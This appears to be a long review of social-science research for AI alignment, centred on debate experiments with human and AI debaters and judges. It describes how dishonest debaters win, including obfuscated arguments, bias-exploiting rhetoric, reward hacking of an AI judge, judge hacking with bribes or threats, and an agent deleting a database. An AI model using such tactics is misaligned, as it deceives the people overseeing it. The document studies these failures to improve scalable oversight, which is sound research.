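The questions about supervision and feedback overlap heavily with the Alignment Project's agenda, but the one about changing values does not. Current methods treat what people want as fixed, even if imprecise. However, someone who has taken a chatbot's advice for a year may come to like the kind of advice it gives. If that person then rates the chatbot highly, the rating partly measures the chatbot's effect on them. None of the Alignment Project's proposals for better rating would detect this, because the person's confidence could be accurate and their preference sincere.

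The organisers think cognitive scientists have missed an opportunity, because they have studied such questions for decades but played little part in how companies build AI. They planned six talks, a panel and half an hour for small groups to work on a research agenda. One of the speakers, Sydney Levine, argues that AI systems should align with an approximation of what everyone affected would agree to, using shortcuts when there isn't time to work it out. Despite the invitation to anthropologists, none of the six talk titles suggests fieldwork in any particular community.

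### Institutions, law and accidents

Curtis, Iyer and colleagues had taken a much wider view in 2024, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. A sociotechnical approach treats an AI system as one part of a larger system that also contains people, companies and laws. Their fifteen proposals came mostly from conversations at a 2023 workshop. The workshop aimed to bring together researchers who worry about advanced AI and researchers who study the harms of existing systems, two groups that had often been in conflict.

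If a coding agent deleted a customer database after its user approved the command, Voudouris and colleagues' programme would naturally lead researchers to ask why the user approved it. Curtis and colleagues would also ask who is legally liable, whether an audit log can establish what caused the deletion, and whether employees who foresaw the danger had any protection if they spoke up. Among other things, they propose studying AI accidents in their social setting and learning from them.

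Curtis and colleagues treat values as partly an institutional matter. A formula for combining people's preferences can't settle who has a say or how to measure what they want. They therefore call for experiments on which kinds of public deliberation produce robust agreement about how to govern AI. They also warn against "democracy washing" and say that deliberation needs real power over the decisions.

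This agenda has plenty of room for lawyers, political scientists and sociologists, but it is much less focused. Irving and Askell's argument is about getting better answers from people, so it gives no particular reason to study liability rules, even though these may matter more for safety than any experiment on raters. Voudouris and colleagues' point about delegation does give a reason. If norms and institutions make it safe to delegate to people, then working out the equivalents for AI agents is an obvious research topic, and it falls outside the five bottlenecks.

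### Jobs and grants

OpenAI said in 2019 that it planned to hire social scientists to work full time on Irving and Askell's questions, but such jobs stayed rare. Around 2022, the computational cognitive scientist who complained about the paper's title guessed that the whole field had between zero and two suitable openings a year. By then Irving had moved to DeepMind, which was hiring for one such post. An applicant reported that the early stages of the hiring process covered neural networks and programming but not research on human participants.

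The critic had run an experiment with thousands of participants and was close to the ideal candidate, but didn't much want the job. The appeal of psychology was understanding how people work, and having people imitate an AI experiment as closely as possible seemed to have little to do with that. If many psychologists feel the same, lack of interest is an obstacle to recruiting them, as well as a shortage of vacancies.

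One objection to the critique was that vacancies show what organisations will pay for, which may be far less than the problem needs. Another reader guessed that the field could usefully employ 5,000 or more social scientists over thirty years. There is little evidence for that number. The objection is still fair, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a salary now.

More money is available today. The Alignment Project's first round drew over 800 applications from 42 countries and led to 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled more than £27 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, so the average was about £450,000. UK AISI lists cognitive science among the funded fields, but none of the three projects it chose to show the portfolio's range is in cognitive science. The closest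 is by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, who are working on rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. They are social scientists, but UK AISI describes their project as theory and doesn't mention experiments on people.

Computer scientists also make up most of the seven expert advisers UK AISI lists for the fund, though the list includes Levine and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar. The institute announced a second round for the summer but has since closed applications. It now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

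The broader kind of research also has some funding. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a separate scheme under which the institute chose 20 projects on the risks of using AI throughout society, for instance in health care and financial markets. Recipients include Gina Neff, for a project on how workplaces can counter such risks, and a team at Ulster University studying AI agents in judicial decision-making.

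The Cooperative AI Foundation granted $500,000 to Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford for a project that is closer to Voudouris and colleagues' concerns and combines psychology and computer science. Participants watch simulated agents help or hinder one another, then evaluate what happened. Gerstenberg and Sadigh hypothesise that people's judgements depend on how each agent contributed to the outcome and what its actions reveal about its intentions. A reviewer needs this kind of reasoning to judge an agent that has deleted some files without consequences.

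Other experiments have relied on short-term funding. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. They did the work through SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, with Voudouris as one of the mentors. SPAR, Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for it.

Shi and colleagues' experience also supports Irving and Askell's claim that experiments on people take special skills. They gathered ratings with and without AI help in separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned participants at random, so differences between the groups may have other causes. For one set of factual questions, they at one stage had about seven unassisted ratings per question but only about three assisted ones. Because they counted the most popular answer as the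 group's answer, the larger groups were more accurate simply because of their size, which reversed the apparent effect of AI help until the team found the problem. They also ran the study without ethics review or an explicit consent procedure, both of which a psychology department would normally require. They disclose all this themselves. One of the senior authors was a cognitive scientist, so having one on the team evidently doesn't guarantee that it will avoid such problems.

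### Which social scientists alignment needs

Read narrowly, the 2019 paper's title means that alignment needs a few quantitative experimentalists who can program. This seems right about the skills needed for questions with right answers. Testing whether raters judge better after a discussion takes random assignment, careful measurement and a fair amount of code, and an ethnographer or a constitutional lawyer would add little. The claim that only a few people are needed is harder to defend, because the critic's count of jobs predates the Alignment Project.

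The broad reading is stronger where people disagree about values. In the care-home case, a psychologist could measure how much of the disagreement remains when the question is worded better. An anthropologist might be better placed to explain what the remaining disagreement means to the families involved. Deciding what a single chatbot should say to all of them is partly a political question. The broad reading also has some practical testimony behind it. A reader of the critique with a background in computing and law, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, had found the sociologists on those teams extremely useful. But the teams were designing laws and regulations, not training models.

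Part of the dispute is about what counts as alignment. If alignment only means making a system act on judgements that somebody has already decided to collect, then questions about institutions belong to AI governance, where Curtis and colleagues put most of their proposals about them. If it also includes deciding whose judgements to collect, political scientists and anthropologists have as good a claim to the work as psychologists.

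Human factors research doesn't fit neatly into either reading, and Irving and Askell didn't list it among the fields they wanted. Its researchers have studied pilots and other people who work with automated equipment for decades, and Shi and colleagues trace their questions to this work. Human factors studies have documented operators who abandoned their own correct judgement for an automated recommendation, and others whose monitoring was worst when they trusted the equipment most. The methods are experimental enough for the narrow reading, but human factors researchers study the person and the machine as one system and treat human error as a symptom of how that system was designed. On that view, Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command partly because they were inattentive and partly because the tool had already shown them dozens of permission requests when nothing was wrong.

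## Experiments in which people play the part of the AI

If people play the AI debaters, as Irving and Askell proposed, researchers can look for faults in a set of debate rules years before any AI system can follow them. Most of this work dates from before 2024, and AI models can now do much of the debating.

### OpenAI's informal trials

The simplest game in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses a photograph of a cat or a dog, which both debaters can see but the judge can't. One debater truthfully names the animal, and the other names the wrong one. They can draw rectangles to show where things are, but the judge can't see what is inside them. At the end each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only information the judge gets that can't be a lie.

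In one game the photograph showed a puppy. The honest debater marked a long, floppy ear, and the liar marked part of the same ear and called it a cat's pointed one. The honest debater replied that part of the head would then have to be in a spot that showed only brick. The liar said the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater said that would create an edge, and marked a rectangle where the edge should have been but which was all one colour. The liar resigned. Each lie had required another about a smaller patch of the picture, until one or two pixels were enough to decide who was right.

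The honest debater won most of these games, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result, because a judge could expose a human liar just by demanding details quickly.

They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. The debaters could quote a little of Wikipedia, but not from any page that answered the question. The first debate asked whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably the same. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly if it may flip coins and occasionally make a mistake. The debaters wrote a transcript to show to other people, so that judges couldn't read their faces. The one layperson in the room had very little input, so the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding that led even this layperson to pick the liar.

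In the next debate the judge could interrupt. The question was how fast a quantum computer can find out whether some setting of a circuit's inputs makes the circuit output "true". The liar described an algorithm that needed only about 10,000 steps for 100 inputs. The honest debater said the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. After several tangents, the debate narrowed to one operation in the liar's algorithm, which takes a small amount from one "amplitude" and adds it to another. In quantum mechanics, the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude, and the probabilities must add up to one. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 are allowed, because their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to one. Moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and their squares add up to only 0.98. The honest debater quoted a sentence from Wikipedia about probabilities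 adding up to one, and a judge who knew no quantum mechanics could follow the rest.

All the judges in this debate chose the answer both experts believed, which counted as right because the question had no proven answer. Irving and Askell present this single debate as an illustration, not as data. The failure was more useful because it suggested that debaters need to hear what the judge is thinking.

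### Slippery words and cross-examination

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began serious work on the problem. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which depend more on understanding than on calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

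The team had first planned to collect large numbers of verdicts from online workers and compare them with those of people who had read only one explanation. But the workers rushed, and the debates didn't work reliably even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. Liars ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or responded with new ones. So the team gave up the statistical comparison and ran debates mostly among themselves, changing the rules whenever a liar found a way to win. This approach finds faults quickly, but it can't show how much better one set of rules is than another.

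Under the new rules, each debater made an argument of two to four short claims and objected to parts of the other's argument. The next round dealt with only one of those objections. This continued until the debaters reached a narrow disagreement, and the judge decided the whole debate on that. The rules made it harder for liars to be evasive. But they also made it easier to be ambiguous, because the 250-character limit on each argument left no room to define many terms.

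One liar argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub needn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any water. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the tub overflow, but that doesn't happen. The liar switched between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

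The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater says something, the experimenters save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The liar therefore has to settle on one meaning of "the iceberg" at the start or risk giving contradictory answers, which the honest debater can show to the judge. If the liar does settle on one meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever step that meaning makes false.

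This is easy to do with software but can't be done with people. Instead, debaters who got an unexpected answer could return to the point where the term first came up and replay the debate from there, which depends on good faith. The team also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate, but hadn't tested this when they first described it. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help in practice. UK AISI still lists this among the results that should be replicated, and notes that more recent human debate experiments have left cross-examination out.

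### Arguments too large to check

A harder problem had already come up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that the water from both would travel equally far, since otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

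In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called such cases "obfuscated arguments" and had no solution to them. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a shipment has 1,024 sealed crates, one of which lacks a part. Both debaters know from the total weight that something is missing, but neither knows which crate lacks it. The judge doesn't understand the weights and has time to open only one crate.

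The liar claims that the shipment is complete because the first 512 crates are complete and so are the other 512. The honest debater has to dispute one half and can only guess which. The liar then divides that half into two groups of 256, and the honest debater guesses again. After ten rounds they are down to one crate, and the chance that it's the incomplete one is 1 in 1,024, so the judge almost always opens a complete crate and the liar wins.

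The judge can't solve this by distrusting large arguments. Suppose every crate is complete and the honest debater says so. A liar can claim that a part is missing somewhere, without being able to say where. The judge hears the same two positions as before and again opens a good crate. To be more likely than not to find a missing part, if there is one, the judge would have to open more than half the crates, which leaves little point in holding a debate.

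A liar can also build this kind of argument deliberately. The liar starts from a false answer, picks a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. Exactly one of those two steps must be wrong, but nobody knows which. The liar then defends each step in the same way, which doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one mistake. Ten doublings give 1,024 steps, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

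This undermined a mathematical reason for optimism about debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had shown that a judge who can make only quick checks could in theory get correct answers to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would know which crate is faulty. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have realistic limits, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could check with their own computing power, in which case they might as well write out the whole proof.

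One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. But an experienced physicist may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to show a layperson why. The same reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. A small group of people had trouble finding the flaws, and better physicists might have found more of them.

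### Judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can judge an argument by judging its parts, an approach it called factored cognition, with no debaters involved. Ought (2020) created short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Judgements of the main claim alone separated true claims from false ones no better than chance, but judgements with one or two levels of supporting steps did better than chance.

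The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, partly because someone has to decide how many doubtful steps are enough to reject an argument. Suppose participants wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time. They will then object to a sound one-step argument 10% of the time, but to at least one step of a sound seven-step argument about 52% of the time. So if participants object to more steps in a longer argument for a false claim, they may have noticed more real flaws or just had more chances to be wrong. Ought's results held across a range of settings, which is mildly reassuring, but Ought described the analysis as exploratory and warned of limitations in the method. The arguments were also much smaller than those that had stumped the debaters at OpenAI.

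### Short debates that didn't help

Researchers at New York University tried next, using comparison groups. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to questions about them. One question asked what an alien ship's main concern was. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, so the writer assigned the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. Writers earned 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and 10 cents for each they persuaded to choose a right one.

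The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story. They saw the story alone, the story with short quotes that the writers had picked out, or the story with both the quotes and the arguments. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes and 71.7% with the quotes and arguments. The quotes seem to have helped, but the arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of respondents said they had mistrusted the arguments and chosen to ignore them.

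Neither writer had replied to the other, although rebuttal is a large part of debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had ten writers add counter-arguments. They also kept only the better half of 32 trial judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. With the story and quotes, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly vanished when the researchers increased the penalty for answering while unsure.

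Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result. Team members graded a sample of the arguments, and the average score was above 7 out of 10 for arguments for right and wrong answers alike. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real dispute that more debate would not have settled.

### A longer debate that did help

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection, but the judge never saw the story and learned about it only from the debaters. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge could ask questions, state how likely each answer was, and either end the debate or continue it. The 19 participants, who took turns judging and debating, included 12 members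 of the university's debate team.

Judges tried to maximise a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, while one who continues twice and ends up 95% sure scores about −0.17 if right and −4.42 if wrong. High confidence therefore improves a judge's average score only if the judge is very rarely wrong when very confident.

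In 154 debates, judges were right 84% of the time. In 96 consultancies, where the adviser had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer, they were right 74% of the time. When the adviser was lying, judges believed the lie 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score in consultancy was −1.24, lower than judges would have received for declaring 50% at the start, because they used more rounds and were often confident when they were wrong.

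Debate probably helped these judges, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than ten points. If debate made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but that calculation treats the sessions as independent, and many of them shared stories and participants. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the figure rose to 4.87%, just under the conventional limit of 5%. They also introduced consultancy only in June, four months after they started collecting debates, and some of the participants had changed by then.

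The analysis of the mistakes is perhaps more informative. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, some of which may have had several faults, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. A rule against stopping early would be easy to add. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser, and it's hard to think of a rule that would fix that.

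### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a benefit when the earlier experiments hadn't. Their judges couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. They could ask about whatever confused them, which the layperson in OpenAI's first expert debate could hardly do. A liar also had to expect a reply, because any debate might go on for another round, whereas a writer in the two-turn experiment knew that nobody would answer the counter-argument.

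The comparisons also differed, which may matter more than any of those reasons. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with seeing the same quotes and no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with hearing from one adviser, a setup called consultancy. Both results could be true if the main benefit of an opponent is to show the judge the other side's evidence. In the 2022 experiments, every judge who saw quotes already had them from both sides, so arguments had little left to add. In consultancy, nobody had any reason to quote the passage that exposed a lie. Consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters did together, so the amount of evidence can't explain the result, and what they left out must have mattered.

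An experiment could test this explanation by hiding the story and showing some judges both sides' quotes without the arguments. If those judges did as well as judges who saw full debates, developers might get much of the benefit of debate from two systems that search for evidence for opposite sides. The pilot for the two-turn experiment was similar to this test, since its judges first answered without the story and sometimes saw only the quotes. But Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose judges and set a time limit, and its debates ended with the counter-arguments. The 2022 and 2023 experiments also differed in their judges, debaters and debate length, so there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed.

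### When human stand-ins are still useful

The best argument for using people is that they found problems early. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, when no AI system could have shown that debate had this weakness, and theorists have since designed new rules to deal with it. Finding the weakness didn't take a large sample, because one convincing case of a liar winning under the rules is enough to show that the rules are flawed.

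Showing that a method works is much harder, because the liars have to be good. Trained debaters seem to lie better than some people feared. In 2023 they deceived judges far more often than GPT-4 did when it played a dishonest consultant. But Michael and colleagues concede that the debaters might still have missed strategies that a stronger liar would find. Liars also often took longer to write, which could have given them away, so the software held back each side's speech until both were ready. The experiment took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, with 19 people and one kind of question. The judges had no strong opinions on these questions beforehand, so the experiment provides little evidence about debates on politics or ethics, where judges usually do.

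Now that AI models can debate, people are mostly useful as debaters where models can't yet follow the rules reliably. That may be true of UK AISI's candidate, prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The estimator only has to say that each crate has about a 99.9% chance of being complete, without finding the faulty one.

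But somebody may then have to judge whether 99.9% or 100% is closer to the truth. Barnes and Christiano had a similar problem with their physics arguments, where judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on the smallest claims. They thought this was probably too much to expect of judges. A trial with a few dozen people could test this before anyone trains a model on the new rules.

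## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI models

By 2024, AI models could argue well enough in ordinary language to replace human debaters. Michael and colleagues had tried AI debaters in 2023 and found no benefit to judges, but a few months later *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit. As in the earlier study, the questions were about a science fiction story that only the debaters could read, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For each speech the model wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two possible answers, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate.

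Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript. This counts against one explanation for why debate helped in 2023 but not in 2022, which is that the 2023 judges could ask about whatever confused them.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speeches were, this time with AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the liar. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. Irving and Askell had hoped for this pattern, but the experiment may have favoured honesty. Training from human feedback had already inclined the models to tell the truth, so they may have been poor liars. The debaters also had to quote from a real text, so a liar couldn't simply invent a different story.

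AI debaters also make experiments on human judges much easier to run. Experimenters don't have to find an expert who is willing to lie, and the same model can argue both sides, so neither side has the more skilled debater. Later experimenters could therefore concentrate on the judges.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with strong views on the topic being debated, which few people have about an obscure science fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, and experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks, which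 both a strong believer in masks and someone who thinks all masks are useless could easily get wrong.

Each judge gave a first answer and a confidence rating. The judge then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, asking them questions, and answered again. GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than today's best, played every debater and consultant and could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancies.

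A single consultant didn't help the judges, even though consultants were more persuasive when they were right. When a consultant contradicted the judge, the judge switched answers 75% of the time if the consultant was right and only 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. But the judges had started out right more often than wrong, so the consultants who disagreed with them corrected about 62 wrong answers and spoiled about 71 right ones. Consultants who agreed with the judge changed few minds, which left a small net loss overall.

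The comparison also depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. Judges were right about 84% of the time when their consultant was right and 37% of the time when their consultant was wrong. By design, consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time. If they had been right in 70% of sessions, and judges had reacted to them in the same way, consultancy would have done as well as debate. Debate therefore beat an adviser whom the judge had no particular reason to trust. That is a sensible test for alignment, where the worry is that the adviser may be untrustworthy, but a poor guide to whether people should replace a mostly reliable chatbot with two that argue.

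Debate raised accuracy by seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63% to 56% and raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore about 15 points for mainstream judges and under 5 for sceptics, and the difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance.

It's less clear that debate overcame anyone's bias. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%, so judges' general views of the pandemic apparently had little effect on their accuracy about these claims. Judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong first answer provide a better test. Debate corrected a third of them and consultancy corrected 42%, a difference well within chance. Judges who were confident and right abandoned their answers much less often after debate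 (13%) than after consultancy (27%).

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the judges scored after a consultancy. After a debate they scored only slightly better than 0.25, mainly because they were too confident.

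A small pool of people judged all 896 sessions. A judge who was unusually gullible, or unusually well informed about vaccines, would have affected many sessions, so the results are less certain than they would be if each session had a different judge.

### Judges who know little about the subject

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by having each of their 507 participants judge only once. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that many people haven't followed, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. One pair concerned the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor. The true statement was that it had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never generated any plasma. Someone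 who believed that nobody had yet achieved controlled fusion would lean towards the false statement. About half the participants started with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three short speeches each. Neither had a hidden text to quote from, so the judge had no verified evidence to rely on. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards agreeing with each other in different words.

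Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on their own, with no real change among people who talked to a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%).

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group began at about 50%. If many of the first answers were close to guesses, the debate group's low start was partly bad luck, and its accuracy would have tended to rise on a second attempt anyway. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Judging by the group sizes that the published percentages imply, about 324 people read a debate and then answered the same question again, and their accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%. A gain of about ten points is still substantial, and it's closer to the seven points that Rahman and colleagues found.

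Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, if a debate convinces you that supersonic airliners existed, you should also do better on a question about an accident involving one. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost as often as the people who answered the question they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over. It may, but the result was not significantly better than chance, and with so few people the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten points either way.

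The judges' confidence after the debate was more informative. People who read debates alone or before a group discussion gave the right verdict 61% of the time, and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern with higher accuracy. Their judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. A developer could therefore train on the confident verdicts and send the other questions to experts or to people with more time. But those other questions would probably include many of the hardest ones, for which developers most need help.

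Khan and colleagues' judges were 88% accurate, far above the 59% here. Verified quotations may account for much of the gap, since they give judges reliable evidence to weigh against a fluent lie. But Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and dropped the weaker ones, and their questions were about stories rather than science. An experiment that gave only some of the debaters verified sources would separate these explanations.

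### Debates in which one side uses rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone can change a judge's verdict. In debates about four detective stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers had suspected. Both debaters had the same facts and were told not to invent any. The judge hadn't read the story.

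For each story, Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate and sixteen altered ones. In an altered debate, one side's later speeches exploited a known weakness in human judgement, such as the tendency to trust an argument because it is longer or sounds more technical. They altered the honest side's speeches as often as the dishonest side's. They kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away. They therefore selected alterations that worked on AI judges, but did not adjust them to work on people.

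Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). For example, if judges of an ordinary debate would split evenly between two suspects, about 59% would pick the butler when the side accusing him used the rhetoric and about 41% when the other side did, even though the evidence against him was the same.

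Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of rhetoric. The estimated effects of the individual kinds ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, and there was no sign that one kind worked better than another. This is unsurprising with so few judges for each kind. The experiment supports the claim that rhetoric of this sort affects verdicts, but doesn't show which kind to guard against. The largest estimate, for longer speeches, is the hardest to interpret because those speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge may reasonably give some weight.

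The altered debates also lacked one of debate's main defences. Irving and Askell expected an honest debater to warn the judge about an opponent's tricks. Liu and colleagues changed only one side's speeches and kept the other side's from the ordinary debate, so nobody pointed out the rhetoric. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it means the 8.6 points measure the effect of rhetoric on an unwarned judge.

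Some evidence suggests that a warning might help. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Perhaps noticing the rhetoric made them discount it. But the question came after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. An experiment could settle this by having the opponent point out the rhetoric in some debates and not in others.

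The order of speaking seemed to matter even more than the rhetoric, though differences between the stories may explain the result. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap may mean only that two of the mysteries were easier. Swapping the order within each story would have separated the two explanations. Carro and colleagues did swap the order of the speeches in their debates, and had both debaters write each round at the same time so that neither could answer the other's latest speech.

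Among the 242 participants who wrote explanations, those who focused on physical evidence rather than a suspect's motive or opportunity were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest helping judges focus on such evidence, perhaps with a checklist like those proposed for courtroom judges. But the participants who focused on physical evidence may have been better at the task to begin with, in which case telling everyone else to look for it would help less than this gap suggests.

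### Accurate on average and still open to manipulation

The experiments in the two 2026 papers measured different things, although the titles seem to contradict each other (in one, people correct their judgements through debate, and in the other, bias compromises debate). Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after an ordinary debate, which measures how much debate helps on average. Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on debates that differed in style, which measures how much a verdict depends on something other than the truth. They didn't ask for an answer before the debate or include a consultancy, so their results can't show whether debate helped their judges overall.

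Both findings can easily be true. Suppose judges are right half the time without help, and 60% of the time after a debate in which both sides argue plainly. If one side uses rhetoric that moves verdicts nine points in its favor, judges will be right 69% of the time when the honest debater uses it and 51% when the liar does. If honest debaters and liars use it equally often, the average is still 60%, and debate still looks helpful. If only liars use it, nearly all of the benefit disappears.

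The implications for alignment therefore depend on which side would use such rhetoric after training. A debater in training has to argue for both right and wrong answers and gets the same reward for winning with either, so it would probably learn to use effective rhetoric for both. The two sides' rhetoric might then cancel out or make verdicts more random. It might also help liars more, because an honest debater who already has the better evidence gains less from style. Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of the same debate, so their results don't favour any of these possibilities.

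Neither experiment tested debaters trained at length against human judges. Carro and colleagues gave instructions to an existing model without training it further. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which style to use, so their experiment shows that people are susceptible to these styles but doesn't show that training would produce them. Khan and colleagues did select speeches for persuasiveness, but only from 16 drafts at a time, and they used an AI model rather than human judges to select them. In the reading-comprehension debates of 2023, where human debaters were motivated to win but had no such training, Michael and colleagues traced only 8% of the judges' mistakes to rhetoric and style. That figure is reassuring about clever students, but a model trained through many thousands of debates before the same judges would be much better adapted to what persuades them.

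So far, the long training runs have used AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued without an opponent learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced. Adding an opponent made the judge harder to fool. People would probably see through that trick, but training with human judges would reward any tricks that did fool them.

### Judge hacking

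Judge hacking is winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Before the term existed, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggested that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might find one in the software that runs the debate. The debater might also try bribes or threats, which would work as long as the judge believed them, even if the debater couldn't carry them out.

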